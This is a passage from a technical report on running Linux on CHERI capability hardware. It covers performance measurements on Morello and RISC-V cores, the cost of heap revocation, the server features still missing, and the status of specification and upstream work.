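Tags also add one bit to every 16 bytes (128 bits) of memory, or about 0.8%. A server with 1 TB of memory would need 8 GB for them. Morello can keep tags in a reserved area of memory, in which case each cache miss needs one access for the data and another for the tag. A small tag cache avoids many of the second accesses. Morello can also put the tags in the bits that normally hold error-correction codes, but a production server needs those codes.

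Programs also need extra instructions to set bounds. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, counted instructions in databases they had compiled for Morello. About two thirds of the new capability instructions set bounds, but new instructions made up less than 4% of the instructions that CHERI affected. The rest were existing instructions, such as loads, that now worked on capabilities.

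### What the Morello prototype showed

The best-known figures come from Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*. They ran seven programs from SPECint 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks, on a copy of Morello built from reconfigurable chips (FPGAs), which let them change the design and measure again. The copy ran at about 10 MHz and took roughly a week to complete the suite, even with the smaller "training" inputs.

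| Configuration | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Purecap code on Morello as built | 28.01% |
| With a workaround for branch prediction | 14.97% |
| Also without a stall when storing capabilities | 7.40% |
| Also with larger store queues | 5.70% |
| Model with 16-byte pointers but no capabilities | 1.8% to 3.0% |

A processor predicts where a jump will lead so that it can start on the next instructions early. Morello predicts the address but not its bounds, so it sometimes has to wait for them. The workaround was to compile the programs to jump through plain integers. Data pointers kept their bounds, but the programs lost some protection against hijacked jumps, so the 14.97% overhead was measured without full protection.

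The stall on stores comes from a check that Morello makes before it writes a valid capability to a page, since some pages are not allowed to hold capabilities. Morello is based on Arm's Neoverse N1 core, which had no efficient way to make a store fault depend on the value being stored. Newer Arm cores have a similar requirement for memory tagging and handle it much better. The store queues were also too small, because Arm had sized them for 8-byte pointers. Storing a pair of capabilities takes two cycles and two queue entries, while storing a pair of integers takes one of each.

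Together, these changes removed about 80% of the original slowdown, which is good evidence that the prototype caused most of it. The last row of the table is weaker evidence. Its estimate may be too low because the programs behind it have wide pointers but use only the address half of each, and some saved registers and tables keep their old size. The team also left out `mcf`, a pointer-heavy program, because its port needed unofficial changes, but the compiler was immature and could improve.

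Watson and colleagues, who include designers of both CHERI and Morello, warn against using Morello's raw speed to predict that of a production chip. Their warning is fair for the 28% figure measured on Morello, but the 1.8% to 3.0% figure is still a projection. They estimate that the extra chip area is less than 6% of the area of the processor cores and their caches.

#### A wider range of programs

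Sun, Singer and Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, measured 20 workloads on a real Morello board under CheriBSD. These are some of them:

| Program | Ordinary | Purecap | Change in time | Loads that fetch a capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lbm`, fluid simulation | 38.0 s | 35.0 s | −8% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA.cpp, language-model inference | 477.9 s | 484.1 s | +1.3% | 0.2% |
| `xz`, data compression | 46.9 s | 50.0 s | +6.5% | 12% |
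| `deepsjeng`, chess | 67.4 s | 78.9 s | +17% | 28% |
| SQLite, database | 18.2 s | 29.3 s | +61% | 50% |
| `omnetpp`, network simulation | 81.7 s | 153.2 s | +87% | 61% |
| `xalancbmk`, XML processing | 53.6 s | 109.1 s | +104% | 81% |
| QuickJS, JavaScript engine | 22.5 s | 59.9 s | +166% | 57% |

Programs that load more pointers generally slow down more. LLaMA.cpp hardly slowed down when running a model with 7 billion parameters, because most of its data is numbers. QuickJS used 36% more memory, and its second-level cache miss rate rose from 2.5% to 5.4%.

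These times include the effects of the prototype's flaws. With the branch-prediction workaround, the slowdown for `xalancbmk` fell from 104% to 45%, but `omnetpp` was still 74% slower and SQLite 55%. The board still had the other two flaws, so it is unclear how much of the remaining slowdown would persist on a better chip.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues later tested databases on the same kind of board. They probably ran Morello Linux, since they used its musl library and describe Linux's signal handling. LevelDB, a key-value store, had an average overhead of 53% with its data in memory and 48% with its data on disk. Redis lost about 5%, and SQLite showed no significant change.

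The SQLite result and the 61% in the table come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Sun and colleagues ran a C program that calls SQLite directly, while the database team used a Python program to send transactions to SQLite. The Python test probably spent much of its time outside SQLite.

Memory use varied in the same way. Redis and LevelDB, which rely heavily on pointers, needed up to 66% more memory, while SQLite needed almost no extra because its indexes are mostly integers. The team also found no measurable slowdown from sub-object bounds in small array tests, so compatibility may be a bigger obstacle to using them than speed.

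For comparison, Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) on a commercial server. MTE gives each 16-byte block of memory a 4-bit tag and checks that the pointer carries the same tag. It slowed in-memory LevelDB by 7%. But a 4-bit tag has only 16 possible values, so a bad pointer can match by chance. In one test, MTE caught only 89% of the out-of-bounds accesses, while CHERI caught them all.

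### RISC-V measurements in 2025 and 2026

Codasip can build the same processor design without CHERI (the A730) or with it (the X730), which allows a more direct comparison. According to Edge, Shaw said in August 2025 that CHERI added less than 5% to the chip area and left the maximum clock speed unchanged. He put the overhead of the CHERI instructions at 3.8% and the overall slowdown for CHERI code at under 5%. A product sheet by Codasip (2024) had listed about 4% more area and "comparable" performance.

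These are the vendor's own figures. Codasip's *An emerging solution* advertises the X730 as the first CHERI RISC-V processor that chip makers can license. *Edge* does not name the benchmarks behind the figures, and results on Morello varied enough between programs that the choice of benchmarks could make a large difference. The X730 is also simpler than a server core. The CHERI Alliance lists it as an in-order design that can start two instructions per cycle, whereas Morello can reorder instructions to keep working while it waits for memory.

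Area percentages also depend on how much of the chip they cover. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a CHERI variant for microcontrollers enlarged the tiny Ibex core by 57% but would add only about 1% to a complete chip.

#### Causes of slowdown on the X730

In March 2026, Shaw presented more detailed results from an X730 on an FPGA, as part of work focused on Linux. One of the small benchmarks, `crc32`, computes checksums with the help of a table in a global variable. The two builds find the table differently:

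```text
Ordinary code               Purecap code
auipc a0, 0                 auipc cs2, 0
mv    s2, a0                lc    cs2, 0(cs2)
```

The ordinary code calculates the table's address from its own position. The purecap code has to load a capability for the table from memory, because a capability derived from the code's own position would not have the table's bounds. The program calls this function many times, and the load adds overhead to each call.

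Codasip has begun work on a compiler optimisation for access to global variables, which Watson and colleagues had also found to be a problem on Morello. Their estimates of 1.8% and 3.0% differ because the first assumes that programs can reach some globals directly and the second assumes that they can reach none directly.

Untuned software can slow programs more than the CHERI hardware does. Shaw's team rewrote several string functions for CHERI, using instructions that many RISC-V processors already have. For long strings, the string-length function sped up from 22 to 133 MiB per second on a 100 MHz processor, or from about 4.4 cycles per byte to 0.7. String comparison became almost three times as fast for long aligned strings but 16% slower for short unaligned ones. A change to musl's memory allocator looked promising in the QEMU emulator but had not brought the expected gain on the FPGA,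 and the team did not yet know why.

#### The open CVA6 core

Capabilities Limited's *CVA6-CHERI Overview* (2026) reports that the open-source CVA6 core completed 1.09 instructions per cycle in ordinary code and 1.02 in CHERI code. If both versions ran the same number of instructions, the CHERI version would take about 7% longer. Purecap code often needs extra instructions, so the real slowdown could be larger.

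Part of the gap comes from a decision to save area. The core can start two instructions per cycle, but its only unit for capability operations shares an entry point with branches, so the core cannot start a branch and a capability operation in the same cycle. Capabilities Limited sees ways to close the gap.

The same slides report a 31% reduction in cycles on SPECint 2006 from starting two instructions at once and improving the data cache. This figure does not measure the overhead of CHERI, because the comparison does not include a core without it. The new cache can use 64-byte lines, which hold four capabilities, instead of 32-byte lines, which hold two. The company also wants to try 128-byte lines.

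### The extra cost of revocation

The Cambridge averages exclude heap revocation, which the team had turned off, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *Baseline and comparison framework*. CHERI Linux does not have heap revocation yet, but *PICASSO* (2026) measured it for programs on a RISC-V core under CheriBSD. The existing revocation method slowed SPEC CPU 2006 by 11% on one core, or 8% when a second core helped, and used 34% more memory because freed blocks have to wait in quarantine.

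*PICASSO* proposes a different hardware design that reduced these overheads to 5% in time and 8% in memory. However, the new hardware slowed CoreMark, a small processor benchmark, by 3.7% to 6.1% even when the program did not use the new feature. Revoking the kernel's own memory would add further overhead.

### System calls, copying and networking

The figures so far mostly measure user programs. When Shaw ran `mcf` under Linux, the program spent 0.54 of its 11.15 seconds of processor time in the kernel, about 5%. A busy network or storage server can spend a much larger share there, so these benchmarks are weak evidence of how a purecap kernel would affect it.

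The averages over whole benchmark suites also come from CheriBSD. Shaw's results come from Linux, and the database tests probably do too. Edge and Capabilities Limited do not say which operating system the X730 and CVA6 comparisons used.

The system-call timings from the 2019 CheriABI work are a poor guide to the speed of a purecap Linux kernel, because they come from a hybrid FreeBSD kernel on a simple MIPS processor. A purecap Linux kernel has more to do, partly because it saves Morello's 31 general registers each time a program enters the kernel, and these take 496 bytes as capabilities, compared with 248 as integers. It then works through lists and trees whose nodes are roughly twice as large.

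Kernels also update shared pointers atomically, so that no other core sees a half-finished change. These updates are slow on Morello. Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested a queue that depends on them and found an overhead of up to 858%. The overhead fell to 149% with more threads, because both versions then spent a larger share of their time waiting. These were user-space tests on a prototype, but a kernel that shares many pointers between cores could have the same problem.

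CHERI should slow the copying of large buffers much less, because the data stays the same size. The database team found no notable slowdown for large copies within a program on Morello. CHERI could make copying faster, since its 128-bit loads and stores can move 16 bytes at a time. Copies between the kernel and programs may behave differently, and Codasip had only started to optimise them in August 2025.

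Network traffic combines these effects. A packet's contents stay the same size, but the kernel's record of each packet grows because it contains many pointers. A server that sends large files would therefore probably slow down less than one that handles millions of small requests. Shaw's next step was to profile a wider range of applications, including `pgbench`, a PostgreSQL benchmark that also exercises the kernel's file and network code. Running `pgbench` on Linux on both the A730 and the X730 would give a much better estimate for servers than `crc32` or `mcf`.

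## What a Linux server would still lack

CHERI Linux can do only part of what an ordinary Linux server does. Such a server starts through standard firmware, loads drivers for whatever hardware it finds, hosts virtual machines or containers, and installs software from a distribution with tens of thousands of packages.

The fullest checklist is the roadmap by Randal and colleagues, who want a production-quality CHERI Linux that matches CheriBSD's features. They class 25 of their 30 topics as engineering and five as research. They count a server distribution as research, although they count desktop and embedded distributions as engineering. The roadmap is undated and some entries predate Codasip's public kernel, so later reports are needed to establish the current state of many items.

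### Starting the machine

In April 2025, Shaw listed the major features that Codasip had wholly or partly disabled in its purecap kernel. Three of them (UEFI, ACPI and kexec) affect how a server starts.

UEFI is the standard interface between a server's firmware and its operating system. The firmware uses it to start a boot loader, and the kernel can call firmware functions later, for example to change which disk the machine boots from. The kernel finds these functions through tables of pointers, which ordinary firmware fills with 8-byte integers. Purecap code expects 16-byte capabilities, so it needs a translation layer to use the tables. The kernel also has to set how much memory the firmware's integer pointers may reach. Randal and colleagues report that nobody had begun to add CHERI support to UEFI loaders.

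ACPI is a set of tables in which the firmware describes the hardware. Some contain small programs that the kernel interprets, such as to turn a device on or off. These programs refer to memory and device registers by physical address, so the interpreter has to make capabilities from those addresses. It can at least give them sensible bounds, because the programs declare the length of each region they use.

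CHERI Linux can start without UEFI or ACPI. In The Capable Hub's boot example, a small firmware layer called OpenSBI starts the kernel, which reads the hardware description from a device tree. An early CHERI version of U-Boot, a common boot loader for embedded boards, also exists. This is enough for development boards, but server operators generally expect UEFI and ACPI so that one installation image works on machines from different makers.

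Kexec lets a running kernel start another one without going back through the firmware. Servers use it to reboot faster and to save crash dumps. When the kernel fails, a small second kernel starts and writes the first one's memory to disk. On CHERI, the old kernel must keep capabilities wide enough to give the new one control of the whole machine. Crash dumps would be especially useful on a purecap kernel, which turns silent memory corruption into crashes that someone has to diagnose.

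Shaw's performance talk and The Capable Hub's *Our Recent Work and Next Steps* (2026), both from March 2026, mention no progress on any of the three.

### Modules and eBPF

Most distributions build one kernel for many machines and keep drivers in loadable modules, so each server loads only the ones it needs. Companies that maintain drivers outside the main kernel source also deliver them as modules.

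Module files have no tags, so when the kernel loads a module, it has to create a capability for every function and variable the module uses, much as a dynamic linker does for a program. The port for processors without an MMU showed that this works for simple modules. Codasip's kernel had modules wholly or partly disabled in April 2025. By August, according to Edge, the team planned to look next at loading modules into compartments, so ordinary module loading may have worked by then, but Edge does not confirm it.

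Shaw listed eBPF among the disabled features in April 2025 but, according to Edge, listed BPF among the working ones in a talk that August. Codasip had planned work on it in between, which explains part of the difference, but Edge also describes user-space BPF support as a "big ticket item" still to do. Most likely the kernel could run at least some BPF programs by August, while the tools that produce them did not yet support CHERI.

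The compiler that turns C into eBPF code does not support capabilities. If a kernel structure starts with three pointers, the third is at offset 16 on an ordinary kernel but at offset 32 on a purecap kernel, so an old monitoring program that reads the third pointer would get part of the second instead. Newer eBPF programs carry information that lets a loader correct the offset, but eBPF registers are only 64 bits wide and cannot hold a capability. Codasip also has to decide how far to support existing binaries.

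Servers use eBPF for monitoring, for container networking and for XDP, which can filter packets as soon as the network driver receives them. Randal and colleagues note that XDP depends on CHERI support in eBPF. Some network cards also run eBPF on their own processors, and according to the roadmap, those processors would ideally have CHERI too.

### Virtual machines

Linux uses KVM to host virtual machines, which is the main purpose of many cloud servers. To run a purecap guest, the host must save and restore the guest's capability registers and preserve the tags in the guest's memory.

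Preserving tags affects every feature that treats a guest's memory as plain bytes. For example, operators often move a running virtual machine to another server by copying its memory over the network. An ordinary copy would transfer the data without the tags, and the guest would fault the next time it used a pointer from memory. The host therefore has to send the tags separately, which would add 0.5 GiB for a guest with 64 GiB of memory.

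Arm had started this work for Morello, although its supported kernel configuration did not include KVM. *Morello Linux Technical Update* (Frascino, 2024) described basic code for saving and restoring capability registers. The code could run ordinary 64-bit Arm guests but did not officially support purecap ones. Frascino also wanted to explore lightweight virtual machines, which would use Morello's Executive and Restricted modes to reduce the overhead of switching between guests, but acknowledged that the current Morello architecture could not do this.

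For RISC-V, Randal and colleagues write that no one had yet considered KVM, and in April 2025 Shaw listed all virtualisation as wholly or partly disabled. CheriBSD is well ahead. Its hypervisor, bhyve, runs purecap guests on Morello and can boot Morello Linux. CHERI Linux has run as a guest on CHERI-seL4, so a server could use it inside a virtual machine before it could use it as the host.

### Devices, RDMA and tags

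CHERI checks the processor's loads and stores, but disk controllers and network cards can write to memory directly, bypassing those checks. Servers often restrict devices with an IOMMU, which grants access in whole pages, typically of 4 KiB. A device allowed to fill a 64-byte buffer can therefore usually overwrite the other 4,032 bytes of the page.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) makes this gap larger. It lets one machine read or write another's memory through their network adapters, and large GPU clusters use it to exchange data quickly. Linux's `CONFIG_INFINIBAND` option, which Shaw listed as disabled in April 2025, provides the kernel's support for it. A transfer works roughly like this:

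1. A program registers a region of its memory. The kernel finds the physical pages, fixes them in place and gives their addresses to the adapter.
2. The program receives a key for the region, which it can send to another machine.
3. The program or the remote machine asks an adapter to read or write part of the region. This request normally bypasses the kernel.
4. The adapter checks that the range lies inside the registered region, then moves the data.

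The kernel can check the program's capability only in the first step. Even that would require a change to Linux's RDMA interface, which passes the address as a 64-bit number. Registration is slow, so programs often register one large region and reuse it. Suppose a program registers 1 GiB, then mistakenly asks the adapter to write 4,096 bytes into a 64-byte buffer inside that region. The adapter will accept the request and overwrite whatever follows the buffer. Arm solved a similar problem in `io_uring` by checking the capability in each request, but that worked because the kernel handled every request.

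Writes from devices must also clear the tag of any capability they overwrite, as ordinary stores do. If a device write changed a capability's bits but left its tag set, a remote machine with access to that memory could forge pointers.

Clearing tags prevents this, but it also stops RDMA from transferring working capabilities. That won't affect most programs, because a pointer is normally useless on another machine. It would be a problem for software that moves memory to another machine and later brings it back, such as a system that uses another server's memory as swap space. The pages would return without tags, and the program would fault when it next used one of their pointers.

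Randal and colleagues say only that the effect of RDMA on tags needs "careful analysis". They add that servers may need DPDK, a set of libraries that lets programs drive network cards directly. DPDK would raise the same question of how to apply a program's capabilities to a device's writes.

A GPU server would also need the GPU vendor to rebuild its kernel driver for the purecap kernel and its runtime libraries for purecap programs. Frascino reported that on Morello, Linux's graphics-driver interface worked fully for ordinary 64-bit programs but only partly for purecap ones.

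### Libraries and languages

Most mainstream server distributions use glibc as their C library, but CHERI Linux uses the smaller musl. A program built against one generally won't run with the other.

Randal and colleagues mention an early CHERI version of glibc for RISC-V, but according to Edge, Codasip's system did not have glibc in August 2025, and The Capable Hub still described it as future work that December. These reports are consistent if the early version belongs to another port. For example, The Good Penguin had used glibc with the Huawei kernel in June 2025.

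A C library needs more than a recompile, as the change log of Arm's glibc port on Launchpad shows. Suppose a program allocates 100 bytes, narrows the pointer to the first 10 and passes it to `realloc`, which resizes a block. The library keeps a wider capability for its own use, and if `realloc` looks that up from the address alone, it can return a pointer with more access than the caller had. The port therefore makes `free` and `realloc` accept only a capability that exactly matches the one `malloc` returned. The compiler would not have caught the excess access, because the original code compiles and runs correctly.

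#### Compilers that run on the server

CHERI Linux depends on LLVM, and by March 2026 The Capable Hub was moving the CHERI changes to LLVM 21. GCC's CHERI support is less mature, and many distributions still need GCC. LLVM can produce purecap code but itself runs only as an ordinary program. Randal and colleagues think this probably blocks a fair amount of software that uses LLVM as a library to compile code at run time. PostgreSQL can do this to speed up some queries, so a purecap build would have to omit that option.

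Just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code as a program runs, are harder to port than ordinary software because they have to emit capability instructions and keep track of pointers in code that no C compiler has checked. Davis reports that the team porting Google's Chromium browser changed about 0.045% of the 27 million lines in its base, or roughly 12,000 lines, and about 0.8% of the 2 million lines in V8, its JavaScript engine, or roughly 16,000. The work had taken about 18 staff-months and was close to producing a usable browser.

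V8 also runs JavaScript on servers, through Node.js, and Java servers depend on a similar compiler. CheriBSD usually runs such programs as ordinary 64-bit programs alongside purecap ones. The Capable Hub reported in January 2026 that CHERI Linux could also run some unmodified programs, so Linux could take the same approach.

#### Rust, Go and containers

Alden (2026) reported in *The first half of the 7.0 merge window* that Linux's Rust support was officially no longer experimental. A purecap kernel can include Rust drivers only if the Rust compiler supports capabilities. Randal and colleagues list two CHERI Rust compilers, both for Morello and both needing an update to a current version of Rust. One difficulty is that Rust uses `usize` both for sizes, which need 64 bits on CHERI, and as an integer as wide as a pointer, which needs 128 bits.

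Docker and Podman, two widely used container tools, are written mostly in Go. Randal and colleagues conclude that building them for CHERI requires a version of Go that supports capabilities. Go has its own compiler and runtime, so CHERI support in LLVM does not extend to it.

The lack of Go may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If CHERI Linux's support for ordinary programs became complete enough, an unmodified Docker could start containers of purecap programs. Docker would not gain CHERI's protection, but Go already prevents most memory errors. All the containers would still share one kernel, which is a more serious limitation.

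### Packages and distributions

Randal and colleagues report that more than 10,000 open-source packages have CheriBSD ports. Many of these packages also run on Linux, and developers can reuse the patches that the original projects have not accepted. But most of the CheriBSD work has focused on desktop software, so servers will need packages that no one has ported yet.

CHERI Linux has a much smaller package collection, which developers build with Yocto, a tool for building embedded Linux distributions from source. In April 2025, Shaw said the number of working packages was rising quickly and that modern software needed few or no changes. By March 2026, The Capable Hub was updating Perl and the debugger GDB. The security-software company wolfSSL later announced that its encryption library ran in purecap form on RISC-V and that its main source code included all the necessary fixes. Other projects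 could then use the library on CHERI without maintaining separate patches.

A server distribution also needs a way to install and update thousands of packages. During a transition, it would have to offer purecap and ordinary versions of the same library and keep them apart. CheriBSD uses separate directories, and The Capable Hub's *Getting Started with Morello and Yocto* describes putting purecap libraries in their own directory on Morello Linux. Randal and colleagues expect package managers to need changes so that they do not satisfy a purecap program's dependency with an ordinary library.

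Building the packages is another problem. Distributions often compile on ordinary machines and use QEMU's user mode to run the few target programs a build needs. QEMU can do this for CheriBSD programs on Morello, but Randal and colleagues list support for purecap Linux programs as work still to do. Until then, these builds need a full emulated system or a real CHERI machine.

### Heap revocation for programs

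CheriBSD protects programs from old pointers to reused heap memory, and Linux does not. CheriBSD's method comes from *Cornucopia* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2020). The allocator marks each quarantined block in a shadow bitmap, a map of freed memory, and the kernel's sweep then clears the tag of any capability that points to marked memory (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, *Scaling CHERI Use-After-Free Protection to Millions of Allocations*, 2026).

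Developers could add the allocator's part to musl or glibc, but the sweep needs new kernel code. *Cornucopia* changed FreeBSD's memory management to track which pages may hold capabilities, so that the kernel can skip the rest. Linux could build on Arm's code for controlling which pages may hold tags.

A Linux sweep would also have to cover capabilities that the kernel keeps for a program, such as a pointer stored by `epoll_ctl` or a buffer address in a pending `io_uring` request. If the sweep missed one, the kernel could later return or use a still-valid pointer to memory that now belongs to another part of the program.

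No one had studied whether revocation was feasible on Linux when Randal and colleagues wrote the roadmap. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Revocation APIs*, the functions that let programs control revocation are available only in CheriBSD. In March 2026, Shaw listed efficient revocation as something to look into. Developers may be able to start on the library side before the Linux kernel supports revocation. The CheriBSD team has a prototype that runs purecap Linux programs on CheriBSD, and with more work it would let developers test revocation in glibc.

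#### What it could cost a database

Revocation may slow a server more than purecap code does. Gülmez and colleagues found that revocation reduced PostgreSQL's throughput on CheriBSD by 23.1% in the `pgbench` benchmark. Revocation sweeps also caused a delay about every 20 transactions, a problem for services that promise quick responses. SQLite slowed by 12% on average and 62% at worst, and its memory use almost doubled. Server operators therefore need to know whether a vendor's overhead figure for CHERI includes revocation.

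With the *PICASSO* hardware design, the loss for PostgreSQL was only 6.2%. The design gives each allocation one of about two million identifiers and records in a table which ones are still valid. Freeing a block invalidates its identifier at once, so the allocator can reuse the memory without waiting for a sweep. The kernel sweeps only when unused identifiers run low. However, the design requires a change to the processor.

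Gülmez and colleagues also ran 1,385 test programs, each with a use after free or a double free. *PICASSO* caught every bug, while CheriBSD's default settings caught all the double frees but none of the uses after free, because those programs accessed the freed memory before anything had reused it.

### Library compartments

A web server that loads an image library gives that library access to the whole process. CheriBSD's dynamic linker can instead put each library in its own compartment. According to CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization*, the linker gives a library capabilities only for the functions and variables that the library's file declares. The linker also inserts code that switches compartments when one library calls another.

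This design assumes that a library is trustworthy when the program starts, but that an attacker can later take it over by feeding it malicious data, such as a crafted image.

Gao, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI* that large programs such as Chromium regularly run with more than 500 compartments in one process. Intel's memory protection keys, found on ordinary processors, provide up to 16 compartments. Of the thousands of C and C++ programs the team tested, only V8 needed source changes, which came to fewer than 300 lines.

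Randal and colleagues expect library compartmentalization to need modest changes to the Linux kernel and substantial work on the dynamic linker. When a signal interrupts a confined library, the kernel must prevent the handler from running on the wrong stack or exposing another compartment's registers. Compartmentalization also requires a way to restrict a confined library's system calls, which PCuABI does not provide.

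The linker work also depends on the choice of C library. musl keeps its dynamic linker and C library in a single file, while FreeBSD keeps them separate, so developers could not simply copy CheriBSD's arrangement.

No feasibility study of library compartments on Linux existed when the roadmap appeared. Shaw said in August 2025 that his team was just getting started, and The Capable Hub still described compartments as future work in December. Even CheriBSD's version is incomplete, although the July 2026 release added support for programs with garbage collectors, which need to scan the stack for pointers.

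The table below compares the three systems. Each entry is dated by its latest report, which may have appeared well after the feature first worked.

| Feature | CheriBSD | Morello Linux | CHERI Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purecap kernel | Yes (July 2026) | No, hybrid (April 2024) | Yes (January 2026) |
| Ordinary 64-bit programs | Yes (July 2026) | Yes (April 2024) | Some (January 2026) |
| Virtual machine host | Yes, bhyve (July 2026) | Early KVM, ordinary guests only (April 2024) | Wholly or partly disabled (April 2025) |
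| Kernel tracing | DTrace (July 2026) | eBPF (April 2024) | `perf` works (March 2026), eBPF tools incomplete (August 2025) |
| Graphics for purecap programs | Full desktop (July 2026) | Partial (April 2024) | Older X11 system (August 2025) |
| C library | FreeBSD's own (July 2026) | musl, early glibc (April 2024) | musl (December 2025) |
| Purecap packages | Over 10,000 (undated roadmap) | Small set beside ordinary Debian (April 2024) | Growing embedded set (March 2026) |
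| Heap revocation for programs | Yes (March 2026) | No (April 2024) | Under study (March 2026) |
| Library compartments in the linker | Yes, but incomplete (July 2026) | No (April 2024) | Future work (December 2025) |

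## Standards, upstream acceptance and hardware

All the CHERI ports of Linux are maintained outside the mainline source tree, which Linus Torvalds releases and from which distributions build their kernels. A developer who changes an internal function in that tree also has to update the mainline code that calls it, but not code outside the tree. A new version of Linux appears every nine or ten weeks, and a port's engineers have to merge it with their own changes and fix whatever no longer compiles. They also have to look for mistakes that do compile, such as a new structure that stores a pointer in a `long`.

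For a production server, late security fixes are the bigger problem. Arm's Morello kernel was still based on Linux 6.7 in October 2025, and 6.7 had stopped receiving fixes in April 2024. Anyone running it on a server would have to pick out the later fixes that matter, adapt each one to code with two kinds of pointer, and test the result. Attackers can read the published fixes to find the holes. Since this kernel's own pointers are plain integers, an ordinary kernel with current fixes could well be safer.

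Codasip's RISC-V kernel has kept up better, reaching 6.18 in January 2026, but only because the company pays engineers to redo the merge.

### The arm64 maintainers' condition

In September 2022, Frascino wrote to Arnd Bergmann to open a discussion of design choices with the wider Linux community. Wilcox's talk on 128-bit pointers had convinced Arm's team that other kernel developers would soon face the same problem of distinguishing addresses from pointers. Frascino cautioned that Morello was "not a committed architecture" and that the maintainers of arm64, Linux's code for 64-bit Arm processors, were not keen to support it upstream until that changed.

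Their reluctance is understandable, because once Linux accepts support for a processor, someone has to maintain it for years, and few kernel developers had a Morello board to test on. Some of Morello's experimental instructions might also never appear in a product. But the condition meant that Linux would not accept the software until Arm committed to the hardware, while Arm was waiting for the results of its experiments. In early 2026, Davis still described Morello as a prototype with a limited run of hardware.

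Some preparatory work reached the main kernel, such as Arm's corrections to misplaced `__user` annotations. The ports themselves had not been submitted by August 2025, when Shaw said in a talk that the compiler changes were the first part of the CHERI Linux work to go upstream. According to Edge, Shaw's team was trying to keep its kernel changes small and in a form the main project might eventually accept. James Morris asked at the talk whether the Morello and CHERI Linux teams would submit their work upstream jointly. Shaw replied that the teams worked closely together, but he did not describe a joint submission. In March 2026, Murray said The Capable Hub had begun to submit patches upstream, and called them "trivial".

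### From specification to C library

The condition for adding CHERI support to the kernel is clearer on RISC-V. Linux's patch guidelines for RISC-V allow support for a new extension once RISC-V International, the membership body that sets the standard, has frozen or ratified the extension's specification, and no single chip maker has to commit to it first.

The rest of the software depends on the specification, which defines the instructions that the compiler has to produce and the emulator has to run. Developers build the kernel with that compiler and test it on that emulator, then build the C library to match the kernel's ABI. Working drafts exist at every level, but a change to the specification can force changes in all of them.

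#### The specification

In *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation*, Kurd (2025) counted seven base architectures that RISC-V would soon have. Four were already ratified, one had 128-bit registers, and two were for CHERI. A base architecture is the core instruction set to which designers add optional extensions. CHERI needs its own because it changes the registers and the pointers that every load and store uses. Kurd, Codasip's chief architect, was describing draft 0.9.5. The two CHERI bases were then called RV32CH and RV64CH, and are now RV32Y and RV64Y. Linux servers would use RV64Y, the 64-bit base.

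RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* had set 15 June 2025 for the freeze and 27 August for approval by the technical steering committee. The project missed both dates. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* explains what a specification has to pass:

1. At the freeze, an architecture review committee decides whether the specification is complete and stable enough to go on. After this point, only critical problems justify a change.
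2. Anyone in the world can comment during a public review of 30 days.
3. The technical steering committee approves the result.
4. The board of directors ratifies it as version 1.0.

In October 2025, the architecture committee was still discussing how to organise and name the CHERI instructions, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*. The journal has no entry for a CHERI freeze up to March 2026, but it has one for RISC-V's server platform specification, which the steering committee froze on 5 February.

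By September 2026, the CHERI draft had reached version 0.9.8. *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* shows that the review was still changing the draft substantially. The editors moved the new instructions to a different part of the encoding space, the set of bit patterns a processor recognises as instructions, so a program compiled for an earlier draft contains the wrong bit patterns. The compiler, the emulator and every processor design have to change together, and developers have to recompile all their purecap software. The editors also renamed instructions and merged two small extensions into the base.

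Anderson explained in *Capabilities Great and Small* in April 2026 that the new base is not compatible with Xcheri, the earlier RISC-V version of CHERI. Codasip's X730, the processor on which the company has developed and measured CHERI Linux, implements Xcheri. Most of the kernel is C, so a recompile should handle most of it, but engineers have to convert the assembly code by hand. The rules for how compiled RISC-V programs pass capabilities to one another were also still in progress.

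#### LLVM

LLVM accepts support for draft RISC-V extensions if developers mark it as experimental, so work on the compiler did not have to wait for ratification. Much of that work concerns LLVM's assumptions about pointers, which are independent of the exact encodings. Suppose a program reads three neighbouring bytes:

```c
a = p[0];
b = p[1];
c = p[2];
```

An optimiser may replace these three reads with a single 4-byte read, which is faster and normally harmless on ordinary hardware if the address is aligned. If `p` has bounds of exactly 3 bytes, the wider read faults on CHERI, even though the program is correct. Anderson, of the chip company SCI Semiconductor, calls this the most pervasive of the unsound optimisations. In another, LLVM copies a pointer by loading it as a 128-bit integer, and the copy loses its tag. Developers have mostly fixed the part of LLVM most at fault.

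Having these fixes in the main project does more than save merge work, because LLVM's developers change its optimisers all the time and can easily reintroduce such a bug if no one tests for it. Some of the groundwork was already in LLVM because compilers for GPUs also have to handle several kinds of pointer.

In January 2026, Alexander Richardson of Google submitted *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) to LLVM. By April, according to Anderson, the main project had accepted types for capabilities and the definition of the new registers. It still lacked the basic CHERI instructions, so standard LLVM could not yet compile a purecap RISC-V program.

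The developers are not submitting the hybrid ABI to LLVM for now and maintain it separately. A hybrid kernel such as Arm's would therefore still need a special compiler even after LLVM fully supports purecap code. This is a reason to prefer the purecap kernel, besides the protection it gives.

#### QEMU, the kernel and musl

LLVM was the first part to go upstream, so the CHERI version of QEMU was still separate in August 2025. Draft 0.9.8 came with scripts that generate some of QEMU's instruction definitions from the specification. These should reduce the risk of errors and the work of updating QEMU when encodings change.

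| Part | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
| RISC-V specification | Draft 0.9.8, not ratified (September 2026) |
| LLVM | Registers and types accepted, basic instructions still to come (April 2026) |
| QEMU | Separate CHERI version (August 2025) |
| Linux kernel | Separate branch based on 6.18 (January 2026) |
| C library | Separate version of musl (December 2025) |

Ratification would remove the formal obstacle to kernel support, but maintainers could still reject the code. Codasip's patches change more than 4,000 files, including many whose maintainers have no interest in RISC-V. The developers would have to persuade these maintainers to use `uintptr_t` or a similar type, which Torvalds opposed in 2022.

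### FreeBSD's head start

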